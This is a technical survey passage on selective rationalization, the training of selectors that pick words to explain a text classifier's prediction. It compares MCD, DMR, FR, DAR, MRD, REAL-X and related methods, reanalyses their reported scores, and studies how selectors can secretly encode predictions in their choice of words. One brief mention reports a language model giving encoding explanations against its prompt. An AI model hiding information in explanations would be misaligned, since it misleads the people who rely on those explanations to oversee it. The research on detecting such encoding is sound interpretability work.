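$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

The probability of a good smell rating is then

$$0.82 \times 0.9 + 0.18 \times 0.1 = 0.756$$

Remarks about taste alone predict the rating correctly 75.6% of the time, compared with 90% for remarks about smell. That accuracy is high enough that a selector may learn to pick remarks about taste if it hasn't yet learned to pick those about smell.

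MCD separates the two by checking whether the unselected text gives any further information about the label, given the selected text. In a causal diagram, taste is connected to the rating by the path taste ← brand → smell → rating. Once the remarks about smell are known, those about taste add no information about the rating, because smell blocks the path. This is called d-separation. A path is blocked if a known variable on it is a link in a chain or a common cause. It is also blocked if two of its arrows point into the same variable, unless that variable or one of its effects is known.

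The paper's Theorem 1 states that, if the label has no causal effect on the text, a rationale contains all the direct causes of the label within the text if and only if it d-separates the label from the unselected text. If the rationale omits a direct cause, d-separation fails because that cause has an arrow straight to the label, which nothing can block. For the other direction, the paper argues that any open path from an unselected word must enter the label through a direct cause, so a rationale that contains all the direct causes blocks it. The assumption rules out paths that leave the label and lead back into the text.

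This second argument works only if every direct cause of the label is in the text. Suppose the brand's reputation also affects the rating directly. Then taste ← brand → rating is a path that doesn't go through smell, and the remarks about taste stay informative however completely the rationale covers smell. The paper describes annotators who assign the rating by reading the remarks about smell, but BeerAdvocate's ratings come from the reviewers themselves. Their impression of the beer causes both the text and the rating, so the text may not contain any direct cause of the rating. (The paper does name other exceptions to its assumption, such as data that someone edits after labelling. There, only the first half of the theorem remains valid.)

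Turning d-separation into a training loss requires a further assumption. D-separation implies that the label is independent of the unselected text given the rationale, but independence doesn't imply d-separation. If the remarks about taste always agreed exactly with those about smell, the rating would be independent of smell given taste. MCD would then accept taste as a perfect rationale, although smell is the cause. Causal research usually excludes such coincidences by assumption. The theorem requires only that the rationale include the direct causes, so the full text always qualifies, and the length penalty removes the other text.

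Independence can at least be expressed exactly as a divergence. The label is independent of the unselected text given the rationale if and only if $P(Y\mid Z) = P(Y\mid X)$, in other words if the KL divergence between the two is always zero. MCD estimates both distributions with one predictor. A round of training looks like this:

```
z = selector(x)
update predictor:  CE(y, predictor(stop_gradient(z))) + CE(y, predictor(x))
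update selector:   penalties on length and continuity

freeze predictor
z = selector(x)
update selector:   KL(predictor(x) || predictor(z)) + penalties
unfreeze predictor
```

The `stop_gradient` blocks the label loss from reaching the selector, which learns only from the divergence and the penalties. This is nearly the reverse of DMR, where the selector learns from the label loss and the matching losses train the predictor. MCD also uses one classifier for both the full text and the rationale, as Huang and colleagues' argument assumes, and trains it on both.

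### The same optimum as the label loss

*D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* presents its criterion as an alternative to maximum mutual information (MMI), the principle behind the label loss, which looks for the words that are most informative about the label. With exact probabilities, however, the KL version of MCD has the same optimum:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\text{KL}\big(P(Y\mid X)\,\|\,P(Y\mid Z)\big)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\log P(Y\mid X) - \log P(Y\mid Z)\big] = H(Y\mid Z) - H(Y\mid X)$$

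The KL divergence averages the log ratio of $P(Y\mid X)$ to $P(Y\mid Z)$ over labels drawn from $P(Y\mid X)$. Averaging over texts as well gives $H(Y\mid Z) - H(Y\mid X)$. Since $H(Y\mid X)$ depends only on the data, minimising this average means minimising $H(Y\mid Z)$. $H(Y)$ is also fixed by the data, so this is equivalent to maximising $H(Y) - H(Y\mid Z)$, the information $Z$ contains about the label.

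In the example, the entropy of the rating is 0.325 nats given the remarks about smell and 0.556 given those about taste. The expected divergence is zero for smell and $0.556 - 0.325 = 0.231$ for taste. Calculated directly, the divergence for taste is 0.068 in the 82% of reviews where smell and taste match and 0.972 in the other 18%, which also averages 0.231. Selecting smell instead of taste lowers the MCD loss by exactly as much as it lowers the label loss.

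The equivalence extends to training. For any predictor $q$, exact or not,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\text{KL}\big(P(Y\mid X)\,\|\,q(Y\mid Z)\big)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(Y\mid Z)\big] - H(Y\mid X)$$

The first term on the right is the ordinary label loss. If the full-text predictions were exact, MCD and the label loss with the same predictor would give the selector the same gradient on average. The derivation assumes that the selector gets only the text as input. If it also receives the true label, as in DMR's main comparison, the rationale can contain information about the label that the text lacks, and the equality fails.

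The criterion therefore can't exclude codes either. If the selector's choice of punctuation gives the predictor as much information about the label as the full text does, $H(Y\mid Z)$ equals $H(Y\mid X)$ and the divergence is zero. The paper instead treats degeneration as another misleading correlation and argues that it disappears once the causal words are known.

Any advantage of MCD must therefore come from approximation and training, and there are three plausible sources. First, MCD hardly moves the selector until the predictor has learned something from full texts. The gradient of the divergence with respect to the predictor's logit on the rationale is the probability predicted from the rationale minus the probability predicted from the full text, and at the start both are near 50%. For the label loss, the gradient is the probability predicted from the rationale minus 0 or 1, so this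 loss moves the selector at once and may amplify an accidental link between hyphens and negative reviews. Second, the full-text probabilities are less noisy than single labels. Third, using full texts trains the predictor on words that the selector doesn't currently keep.

The paper reports that MCD's rationales match annotators' much better than those from methods based on the label loss, and that MCD converges faster than FR on two beer aspects. These comparisons are between complete methods, so they don't isolate the effect of the divergence. Isolating it would require training the selector with the label loss while keeping MCD's predictor and update schedule. A version with Jensen-Shannon divergence, for which the equality with the label loss no longer holds exactly, also beat the older methods.

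Approximation also changes what the explanation means. If the true probability is 90% but the predictor estimates 80% from the full text, MCD trains the selector to find words that also produce 80%. This makes MCD less suited to finding the causes of a rating, but better suited to explaining the predictor.

### Matching what remains

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, turn MCD's objective around. Their method, MRD (Maximizing the Remaining Discrepancy), removes the rationale and makes the prediction from the rest differ as much as possible from the full-text prediction. The selector maximises

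$$\text{KL}\big(P(Y\mid X)\,\|\,P(Y\mid X_{-Z})\big)$$

where $X_{-Z}$ is the text without the rationale. They start from the observation that earlier methods, including MCD, still reward misleading words more than irrelevant ones. Some methods counter this with a penalty on misleading words, but its weight is hard to set. If it is too small, remarks about taste remain attractive, and if it is too large, the selector may settle for irrelevant words.

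For the smell rating, the two objectives have these values in nats:

| Rationale | $H(Y\mid Z)$ | MCD's divergence (lower is better) | MRD's divergence (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the bottle (irrelevant) | 0.693 | 0.368 | 0 |
| Taste | 0.556 | 0.231 | 0 |
| Smell | 0.325 | 0 | 0.231 |
| Smell and taste | 0.325 | 0 | 0.368 |

Under MCD, a selector that starts with the colour of the bottle improves by moving to taste, where it may get stuck. Under MRD, only a move to smell helps, because removing the remarks about colour or taste leaves those about smell in the text. MRD therefore ranks the rationales differently from the label loss, even with exact probabilities. But adding taste to smell raises MRD's score further, so MRD again needs a length penalty to keep taste out.

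MRD has a weakness when a review contains redundant evidence. If "pretty gross" and "no head, no lacing" are each enough to predict the class, removing one leaves the other, so MRD scores each phrase as low as an irrelevant detail like the colour of the bottle. The selector gains only by removing both. Either phrase alone would satisfy the label loss and MCD.

The larger change is that Liu and colleagues train the predictor on full texts and on texts without the rationale, but never on the rationale itself. The prediction therefore no longer depends only on the displayed words, which was the property that made select-then-predict models attractive. Restoring it would require training another predictor on the selected words. Without that, MRD shows which words are necessary for the full-text prediction, but not whether they are sufficient.

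## Measured agreement with human-marked rationales

Huang and colleagues present distribution matching as a way to make rationales more faithful, but their main evidence is overlap with the words that annotators marked. The papers on FR, DAR and MCD rely on the same scores. In the DAR paper, Liu and colleagues argue that this is enough because the predictor receives only the selected words, so they treat faithfulness as settled and concentrate on plausibility. But that guarantee covers only the predictor, and a good overlap score is no evidence of how the selector chose the words.

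### What the annotators marked

For the beer reviews, agreement with the human-marked rationales is a weak measure even of plausibility. According to *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025), annotators assigned each sentence of about 1,000 reviews to one or more aspects. The aroma rationale therefore includes every sentence about aroma, whether or not it supports the rating. If a reviewer praises the smell of the hops, complains of a smell of wet cardboard and gives a low rating, the annotation covers both remarks. A selector that selects exactly the sentences about aroma gets a perfect F1, even if the rating depended on only one of them.

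A system can also score well without any connection to the classifier. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu and colleagues compare their rationale models with Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose language model, and get comparable results, even though the words Llama selects can't explain another network's prediction.

*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which legal experts read only the passages that a method had extracted from court documents to explain predictions of case outcomes at the European Court of Human Rights. The experts found much of this material only weakly relevant to the outcome. This test also measures plausibility, since a classifier may well have relied on weakly relevant passages.

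### DMR and its base model

DMR builds on CAR, a method by Chang and colleagues (2019) that selects separate rationales for the positive and negative classes. Huang and colleagues compare the two methods when each selects about 10% to 12% of the text. The table also includes the basic design, with scores that Liu and colleagues quote from the CAR paper.

| F1 | Basic design | CAR | DMR |
|---|---|---|---|
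| Beer: appearance | 56.2 | 59.9 | 64.7 |
| Beer: aroma | 57.3 | 40.1 | 54.3 |
| Beer: palate | 47.5 | 50.9 | 51.7 |
| Hotel: location | 48.6 | 51.7 | 53.1 |
| Hotel: service | 39.1 | 41.1 | 43.3 |
| Hotel: cleanliness | 33.0 | 31.2 | 33.7 |

DMR beats CAR on all six aspects. The largest gain, on aroma, is partly due to DMR keeping more of the text (11.7%, compared with 10.3% for CAR). If DMR had kept 10.3% with the same precision, its recall would have been about 42% instead of 47.6%, and its F1 about 50, still 10 points above CAR. But CAR does unusually badly on aroma, and the basic design, which Huang and colleagues leave out of this comparison, scores 3 points higher than DMR.

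The hotel gains are only 1.4 to 2.5 points, and each hotel test set has 200 reviews. If the standard deviation of F1 across reviews is 30 points, which seems realistic for such short rationales, the average over 200 reviews has a standard error of about 2 points. The gain on cleanliness is also doubtful because Huang and colleagues give CAR's score as 31.2, while Liu and colleagues give it as 33.9, and both cite the CAR paper. With the higher score, DMR is slightly worse than CAR.

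In this comparison, both selectors also received the true label of each test review. The comparison between DMR and CAR is still fair, but their scores are hard to compare with those of methods whose selectors receive only the text. A selector given a positive aroma label only has to look for praise. *FR* suggests that the label helps most when the rationale is very short.

### Removing the matching losses

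The best evidence that matching itself raises the overlap comes from an ablation, in which Huang and colleagues remove first the feature loss and then both losses. These are the F1 scores with about 12% of the words kept:

| Version | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both losses | 66.1 | 56.1 | 53.6 |
| Without feature matching | 63.5 | 52.6 | 50.9 |
| Without either | 59.6 | 50.0 | 49.8 |

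The order is the same when about 9%, 16% or 24% of the text is selected, so it holds in all twelve comparisons. Such a consistent order would be very unlikely if the losses had no effect, although more careful tuning of the full version could also produce it.

Each loss's contribution is much less clear. The score of 63.5 for appearance doesn't match the precision of 77.0% and recall of 51.5% printed beside it, which give 61.7. Using 61.7, feature matching adds 4.4 points instead of 2.6, and output matching adds 2.1 instead of 3.9. The ablation has no version with feature matching alone, so it can't show whether the feature loss would help without the teacher.

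The contributions of the two losses also vary widely with rationale length. When rationales contain about 16% of the text, the output loss adds 15.5 points to F1 for aroma and 0.5 for palate, while the feature loss adds 1.1 and 8.2. The 15.5-point gain probably reflects one bad training run of the model without either loss. That model's F1 for aroma is 50.0 at 12.9% of the text, 36.8 at 16.1% and 52.2 at 24.1%. Annotators marked 15.6% of the text for aroma, so F1 should be among its highest near that length.

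### The comparison with INVRAT

Huang and colleagues also compare DMR with INVRAT, by Chang and colleagues (2020), which looks for rationales that predict the label equally well in different parts of the data. DMR scores higher in eight of nine settings. The exception is palate at the middle length, where DMR scores 44.0 and INVRAT 48.0. DMR has both lower precision and lower recall there, so the gap isn't explained by DMR keeping less text (15.7% against 18.1%).

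The eight wins are weaker evidence than they appear. Huang and colleagues copied INVRAT's scores from the INVRAT paper and trained DMR on a different split of the beer reviews, because the original split was not available. DMR's split was probably easier. *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* reports that INVRAT used the raw reviews, while *FR* and the DAR paper say DMR used the easier decorrelated subset.

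DMR's own scores also differ between the tables. With about 16% of the text selected, DMR scores 56.4 for appearance and 44.0 for palate in the comparison with INVRAT, but 67.5 and 51.4 in the ablation. With the ablation's palate score, DMR would have beaten INVRAT on palate too. One possible reason for the difference is that Huang and colleagues seem to give the selector the teacher's predicted labels in the comparison with INVRAT but may have given it the true labels in the ablation. If so, using the true label raises DMR's scores more than either matching loss usually does.

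### Classifying from rationales and from full texts

One of DMR's experiments measures how well the rationales predict the label instead of how well they match the annotations. In that experiment, F1 combines the precision and recall of the predicted classes.

| Input | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationales | 90.3 | 85.8 | 81.4 |
| Full texts | 91.7 | 86.2 | 80.5 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that a classifier trained on the rationales does about as well as one that uses full texts. But similar average performance doesn't show that each rationale leads to the same prediction as its own full text, which is DMR's aim.

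In the clearest case, palate, the rationale classifier recognised 71.8% of the positive reviews and the full-text classifier recognised 70.1%, or 718 and 701 of every 1,000. These correct predictions could overlap in as many as 701 reviews or as few as 419, so the two classifiers could disagree on anywhere from 17 to 581 reviews. Both learned from the same labels, so the true number is probably nearer the low end, but only a review-by-review comparison can establish it.

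If the selector received the true labels in this experiment too, the result means even less. The selector's choice of words could then reveal the label, and that alone could make the rationales do better than the full text.

### Re-running DMR

FR and DAR, which share several authors, both report results from re-running DMR's published code on the beer reviews. The length of the rationales was adjusted to match the share of text that annotators had marked. Both papers give DMR the same scores, 70.7 for appearance, 59.3 for aroma and 52.0 for palate, so the numbers almost certainly come from one re-run.

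The papers compare these numbers with different versions of the basic design. The DAR paper uses scores of 72.8, 65.9 and 51.0 from *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, where the selector picks one whole sentence, which suits annotations made up of whole sentences. *FR* uses a version that picks individual words, as DMR does, and reports 72.3, 58.1 and 65.5. Compared with this word-level version, DMR is slightly worse on appearance, slightly better on aroma and 13.5 points worse on palate.

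DMR's one win over the whole-sentence version, by a point on palate, depends on how the papers calculate F1. The whole-sentence model has a precision of 55.5% and a recall of 54.3%, which would normally give an F1 of 54.9, but its reported F1 is 51.0. That figure is probably an average of the F1 scores for each review. The usual formula, which fits DMR's scores, would give the whole-sentence model 77.0, 70.6 and 54.9, and DMR would lose on all three aspects.

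This doesn't prove that matching fails. The people who re-ran DMR were proposing rival methods, and they changed the rationale length, so the original settings may no longer have been suitable. They also used a single random seed, though they say DMR's best settings vary a lot from seed to seed. Huang and colleagues describe DMR as insensitive to the weights of its two matching losses, but these are only some of the settings. On the other hand, Liu and colleagues gave the methods they re-ran an advantage by reporting each one at the point in training where its test F1 was highest, while they reported DAR at the point where its accuracy on separate development reviews was highest.

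A method's scores can change a lot between implementations. With about 10% of the text selected in the decorrelated beer reviews, the basic design scores 47.5 for palate in the CAR paper and 58.7 in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*. For appearance, it scores 56.2 in the CAR paper and 48.8 in the later one. DMR's original results are 16 points better than the 2025 scores on appearance and 7 to 9 points worse on the other two aspects. A2R, which also picks whole sentences, is more stable, with a standard deviation of F1 between 0.4 and 0.8 points.

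In *Breaking Free from MMI*, Liu and colleagues tune the basic design first, then use the same settings for their own method and one other variant. This reduces one source of bias, since a new method can't do better just because they spent more time tuning it.

### FR, DAR and MCD

The later methods score clearly higher than DMR when rationales are about as long as the annotations. All the models in this table use small recurrent networks and select individual words.

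| Method | Beer: appearance | Beer: aroma | Beer: palate | Hotel: location | Hotel: service | Hotel: cleanliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic design | 72.3 | 58.1 | 65.5 | 47.1 | 33.5 | 31.6 |
| DMR | 70.7 | 59.3 | 52.0 | 53.1 | 43.3 | 33.7 |
| A2R | 72.5 | 63.2 | 57.4 | 43.1 | 37.2 | 33.3 |
| FR | 82.8 | 73.4 | 67.0 | 57.1 | 44.8 | 38.7 |
| DAR | 79.8 | 74.4 | 66.6 | 56.0 | 48.4 | 39.5 |
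| MCD | 80.1 | – | – | – | 47.8 | – |

DMR's hotel scores are the originally reported ones, for which its selector received the true labels. DAR and MCD still score 4 to 5 points higher on service without giving their selectors the labels. Both methods use full-text training to guide the selector, whereas DMR's matching losses train only the predictor, so the results fit the idea that the full-text signal should reach the selector. But FR, which has no matching loss, does about as well as DAR overall and better on three of the six aspects, though the DAR paper's tables omit it.

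FR's advantage also shrinks in later work. In 2025, Liu and colleagues re-ran FR alongside the basic design at three rationale lengths. With about 10% of the text selected, FR led by 0.5 to 2 points. With about 20%, it led by 8 points on appearance and almost 20 on aroma, but trailed by 7 on palate.

MCD's main results come from the harder raw beer reviews. With about 10% of the text selected, *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* reports these scores:

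| Method | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic design | 23.6 | 37.6 | 24.0 |
| INVRAT | 36.2 | 40.1 | 39.5 |
| FR | 52.6 | 52.1 | 42.3 |
| MCD | 63.9 | 65.8 | 53.1 |

The first two rows are copied from another paper, but the authors ran FR themselves. MCD beats FR by 11 to 14 points, though its lead shrinks to 3 to 8 points when the rationales make up about 20% of the text. This comparison doesn't include DMR.

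### Deliberately bad starting points

Degeneration and interlocking are hard to observe in ordinary training, so several papers start one network in a bad state and test whether the model recovers. The first kind is the A2R test from the previous section, in which the predictor starts out trained on first sentences alone. When it starts with 20 epochs of this, the final F1 scores are:

| Aspect | Basic design | A2R | FR | DAR |
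|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma | 11.0 | 46.3 | 70.6 | 74.2 |
| Palate | 0.6 | 0.6 | 52.9 | 59.8 |

The basic design still classifies 75.6% of the palate reviews correctly with an F1 of 0.6, so accuracy is almost no help in detecting that the rationales are about the wrong aspect. FR and DAR select words here, while the other two methods select sentences, so the results aren't quite directly comparable.

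In a related test, *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* adds a misleading clue to the data instead of changing the networks. The first sentence of each review begins with a comma or a full stop, and the choice of mark matches the label 80% of the time. For aroma, the basic design selects the first sentence in 99.9% of reviews and its F1 falls to 3.4, while A2R still reaches 53.2.

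The other kind of test, introduced in *FR*, starts with a bad selector. Before joint training, the selector learns to keep the first token of positive reviews and drop it from negative ones. The predictor can then tell the class from whether that token is present, much like the hyphen code. The table shows F1 for palate by how accurately the selector signalled the class when joint training began.

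| Selector's initial accuracy | Basic design | FR | DAR | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 66% | 42.7 | 63.4 | 53.6 | 62.6 |
| About 71% | 10.8 | 58.1 | 51.2 | 61.4 |
| About 75% | 8.8 | 51.0 | 49.7 | 63.1 |

At the strongest setting, the basic design classifies 87.6% of reviews correctly, more than any of the others. FR and DAR both train the selector through the label loss, and both get worse as the initial code gets stronger. MCD is hardly affected, which makes sense because the label loss never trains its selector and so gives it no direct reward for a code that works.

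None of these papers runs either test on DMR. This is a serious gap, because DMR's losses are meant to stop the predictor from relying on such codes, and a high F1 after an ordinary start doesn't show that the losses would do so.

### BERT and other pretrained encoders

For most methods, replacing the small recurrent networks with pretrained language models makes the rationales far worse, although one would expect an improvement. These are F1 scores for beer appearance on the decorrelated reviews. ELECTRA, used here in a small version, is a pretrained model similar to BERT.

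| Method | Recurrent network | ELECTRA | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic design | 72.3 | 13.7 | 14.7 |
| FR | 82.8 | 14.6 | 29.8 |
| DAR | 79.8 | – | 72.8 |
| MCD | 80.1 | 85.2 | 87.1 |

MCD is the only method that gains from the larger networks. The 72-point gap between MCD and the basic design with BERT is too large to be noise, but much of it arises because the basic design failed to train at all. The MCD paper warns that results with pretrained models are very sensitive to the settings, and it asks other researchers to test their claims on small networks until someone understands why. Its tables list the F1 of FR with ELECTRA on appearance as 14.6 in one place and 18.0 in another.

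Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*. Each layer of BERT mixes information from the whole text into every token, and by the last layer the tokens' features are so similar that the selector can hardly tell useful words from useless ones. They measured the total variance of the features across a text's tokens and found that it drops sharply in the last layer.

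They also counted how often the basic design with BERT predicts correctly from a nearly meaningless rationale. For aroma, 17.5% of test reviews met three conditions: the prediction was correct, the rationale contained at most 30% of the human-marked words, and at least half of the rationale was punctuation or function words such as "the" and "of". Lowering the last threshold from half to 30% raises the share to 69.8%, but ordinary English sentences often meet that threshold too.

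Their method, PLMR, selects words in BERT's earlier layers, where tokens still differ, and predicts from the later layers. It also trains the predictor on full texts and penalises the model when the label loss on the rationale exceeds the loss on the full text. This is a looser demand than matching the probabilities, because a rationale may predict the label better than the full text does. With 10% of the text selected, the F1 scores are:

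| Version | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLMR | 56.8 | 64.0 | 50.2 |
| Without the full-text losses | 55.0 | 59.5 | 47.1 |
| Basic design with BERT | 25.2 | 32.0 | 29.7 |

Most of the improvement over the basic design comes from choosing words in earlier layers, and the full-text losses add 2 to 5 points. Yuan and colleagues remove both losses together, so the penalty alone may add less. In their comparison with recurrent models, PLMR's F1 for appearance is 70.0 at nearly the same length. Their two scores for the same method differ by 13 points, which is several times the gain from the full-text losses.

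## How a rationale can match the full prediction without explaining it

Suppose a teacher gives half of the beer reviews an 80% probability of being negative and the other half 30%, and every review contains both a comma and a full stop. The selector keeps only a comma from each 80% review and only a full stop from each 30% review. A predictor trained alongside the selector learns to output 80% for a comma and 30% for a full stop, so its divergence from the teacher is zero even though the rationales explain nothing about the beer.

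A rationale encodes the prediction when the choice of words, rather than their meaning, conveys it. The simplest example is the hyphen that marks negative reviews in degeneration.

### How much a mask can carry

Jethani and colleagues prove that encoding is the best solution for a selector and predictor that train together, at least when the input fully determines the class. If there are no more classes than features, and the penalty rises with the number of kept features, the optimum keeps at most one feature per input. The proof counts masks. With $D$ features, the number of masks that keep at most $j$ of them is

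$$\sum_{i=0}^{j}\binom{D}{i}$$

For $j = 1$ this is $D + 1$, which is enough to give each class its own mask. The selector determines the class and passes it on through the position of the feature it keeps. A solution that keeps more features can't predict any better and incurs a higher penalty.

A further lemma extends the argument from labels to probabilities. The selector needs only one mask for each probability the predictor has to output. A review of 145 words has 146 masks that keep at most one word, enough to convey any probability to within about a third of a percentage point. Allowing two words gives 10,586 masks and an error below 0.005 percentage points. A flexible enough selector could therefore encode a teacher's soft targets while keeping almost as few words as it would need to encode labels.

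The lemmas show that such codes exist but not that training produces them, though L2X did learn one in the digit experiment mentioned earlier. It reached 96% accuracy from one of 784 pixels, close to the 97.8% of a classifier that received the whole image. A network trained on randomly masked images got 11.4% from the same pixels, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

Many rationale models aim for a target length instead of penalising every word, so the first lemma doesn't apply to them directly. A target length gives a code even more room, because there are about $10^{20}$ ways to keep 15 of 145 words. Fourteen of the words can look sensible while the fifteenth carries the message.

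### What DMR does about the comma code

Most parts of DMR either ignore the code or favour it.

| Part of DMR | Effect on the comma code |
|---|---|
| Length and continuity penalties | Favour it, because the rationale is a single token |
| Label loss | Rewards it, because the punctuation mark conveys how likely each class is |
| Output loss | Has no divergence left to reduce, and doesn't train the selector |
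| Fixed teacher | Can't learn the code, but never receives the rationale and so can't expose it |
| Class label as input to the selector | Makes a code for the class easier, because the selector doesn't have to work out the class |
| Feature loss | Restricts the code for some kinds of predictor |

The feature loss matters because computing it requires running the predictor on the full review as well as the rationale. Suppose the predictor has a single feature and outputs its value as the probability of the negative class. If it scores each token separately and takes the maximum, every full review scores at least 0.8, because every review contains a comma. The rationales score 0.8 or 0.3, with an average of 0.55. The difference in means alone adds at least 0.25 to the feature loss, and this predictor can't remove that difference while still using the code.

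A recurrent network or a transformer can treat a rationale containing only a comma as a signal and still process full reviews normally, so that half of the inputs score 0.8 and half score 0.3 on both the full text and the rationale. All the moments then agree, and the feature loss is zero. A loss that compared each review with its own rationale would also be zero if the predictor reproduced the teacher's output on the full text. The feature loss makes the signal harder to learn, since the predictor has to respond differently to the same comma in different surroundings, but it doesn't rule the signal out.

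### Codes that look like reasons

Zheng and colleagues construct an extreme case. An ordinary classifier receives the whole text, and a selector keeps the first word if the classifier predicts positive and the first two words if it predicts negative. A predictor then only has to count the words to reproduce the classifier's prediction, so the full model is as accurate as the classifier.

Anyone who looked at these rationales would notice the problem, so the paper changes the selector to hide it. The selector now keeps the three most positive words when the classifier predicts positive and the three most negative when it predicts negative. A single network can learn to imitate this two-step procedure, so the model again has the usual selector and predictor. Its rationales would look reasonable and might score well against human annotations, even though the original classifier might have relied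 on the director's name.

Jacovi and Goldberg call a rationale with a hidden signal a Trojan explanation, while the disguised version is a case of their dominant selector. They attribute both failures to a mismatch between how the model works and how people interpret it. People take highlighted words as the evidence that led to the decision, as they would if a person had highlighted them. An explanation can describe part of the computation correctly and still mislead them if the computation doesn't work as they expect.

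The standard reply is the exclusion guarantee, which Liu and colleagues count among the design's main attractions. It holds even in the comma example, where the predictor does respond to the comma. But by the time the predictor receives the comma, the selector has already made the decision with access to every word.

Zheng and colleagues, who want the selector explained too, compare a rationale to the last hidden features of an image classifier. These features also summarise the input, but nobody accepts them as an explanation because a black box produced them. The comparison goes a little too far, since people can at least read the selected words. But their experiments do show that selectors are hard to predict. When they replaced one word in a sentence, more than 70% of the changes in one model's selections occurred at other words. They also showed ten of a model's decisions to graduate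 students who knew machine learning, then asked them to match rationales to the original and altered sentences. The students got 45 of 80 pairs right, where guessing would give 40.

Such instability is only weak evidence of encoding, because a selector may switch between two equally good phrases for no important reason. People therefore can't detect a code just by studying examples.

### A definition of encoding

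Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, separate what the selected words say from what their selection reveals. Let $x_v$ be the words at positions $v$, and let $E_v$ be 1 if the selector chooses exactly those positions and 0 otherwise. A selector encodes if, for some set of rationales that occurs with positive probability,

$$y \not\perp E_v \mid x_v = a$$

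Even when the words at these positions are known, the label still depends on whether the selector chose those positions. In the comma example, 55% of all reviews with a comma are negative if the teacher's probabilities are right. Among reviews in which the selector chose the comma, 80% are negative, so the choice adds information about the label beyond the comma itself.

The definition also covers less obvious codes. In the text "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great," a selector can use "not great" to infer that the review is negative and then display "terrible", which is generally a stronger sign of a bad review. The prediction is correct, but the displayed word describes the day rather than the movie.

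Another kind of encoding leaves out features that only decide which other features matter, like the troponin result in the earlier medical example. Puli and colleagues illustrate it with three fair coins $a$, $b$ and $c$. If $c$ is 1, the label equals $a$ with a probability of 90%, and if $c$ is 0, it equals $b$ with the same probability. The selector shows $a$ in the first case and $b$ in the second. A predictor that knows which coin it received is right 90% of the time, the same as with all three coins, so the match is perfect. But $a = 1$ on its own implies a label of 1 with a probability of only

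$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.7$$

The other 20 points come from $c$, which the reader never sees.

A rationale that doesn't encode contains all the predictive information used to choose it. This standard rules out some selections that most people would call good. Suppose a selector for aroma keeps "nice" only where it describes the smell. The choice to keep the word then carries information that the word itself doesn't, so the selector encodes. Keeping "smells nice" would avoid some of the problem but make the rationale longer. A selector that always shows the first ten words doesn't encode at all, but its rationales may be useless.

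Encoding also occurs in networks that weren't trained for the purpose. The same paper, *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, reports that a language model produced encoding explanations of movie-review sentiment even though the prompt asked for non-encoding ones.

### Training the predictor on random subsets

In Jethani and colleagues' REAL-X, the predictor learns only from random masks, never from the selector's choices. The selector then looks for short subsets that lead this predictor to give the label a high probability. In the comma example, such a predictor would output 55% for a comma and 55% for a full stop, because random masks keep both marks equally often in every kind of review. The average divergence from the teacher would be 0.13 instead of zero, and the selector could lower it only by choosing more informative words.

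On the digits, REAL-X reached 93.8% accuracy with its own predictor and 86.7% with a separately trained evaluator. Both the evaluator and REAL-X's predictor learned from random masks, which gives REAL-X an advantage, but L2X's accuracy fell to 11.4% with the evaluator, too large a drop for that advantage to explain. In a test of plausibility, two radiologists ranked four methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays by whether they showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method 2.29.

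In three artificial datasets, the sign of one feature determined which other features affected the label. REAL-X selected this feature every time, while the three jointly trained methods selected it in 24% to 62% of cases.

This success depends on the length penalty. In the three-coin example, a predictor trained on random subsets has an expected label loss of 0.693 with no coin, 0.441 with the relevant one of $a$ and $b$, and 0.325 when it also receives $c$. If the penalty per coin is between 0.12 and 0.25, REAL-X does best by selecting a single coin, so the rationale omits $c$. Puli and colleagues prove that this encoding selector is among the best by the same criterion whenever the rationale is limited to one feature.

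Random training masks also don't stop a disguised code like that of Zheng and colleagues, since strongly positive words are informative in any context. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) demonstrates this by choosing words by how strongly they are associated with the class that a model predicted, using no other information about how the model reached its prediction. Given ten such words per movie review, an evaluator trained on random masks reached an accuracy of up to 83.7%.

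DMR could adopt REAL-X's safeguard by training its predictor to reproduce the teacher's probabilities from randomly masked reviews and using the output loss to train the selector. The selector would then no longer be rewarded for choosing commas, but this would not show that the teacher itself had used the selected words.

### Replacing the gaps with random values

In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) want to keep training the selector and predictor together. They object that the number of possible subsets REAL-X's predictor must handle grows exponentially with the number of features. Their remedy is to change what replaces the dropped features.

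Their example is a café whose profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate on days below 20°C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea on warmer days. Temperature matters every day. But if the model replaces dropped features with zeros, the selector can drop temperature on all warm days, and the predictor learns that a temperature of zero means "warm". The explanation then omits temperature on those days without any loss of accuracy.

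Hide&Seek fills the gaps with random values from the data. The predictor receives

$$z_j = m_j x_j + (1 - m_j)\,\hat{x}_j$$

where $m_j$ is a mask value between 0 and 1 and $\hat{x}_j$ is a random draw for feature $j$. Since $m_j$ can take any value in between, ordinary gradients can train the whole model. The length penalty starts near zero and grows with the square of the training time, so that the model learns to predict before it has to be brief.

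Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage is impossible if the filled-in inputs have the same distribution as the originals. To guarantee this, they would have to draw the missing features jointly, given the ones that remain. They instead draw each feature separately, so a predictor could in principle recognise unrealistic combinations. They report no leakage in their experiments, even with highly correlated features.

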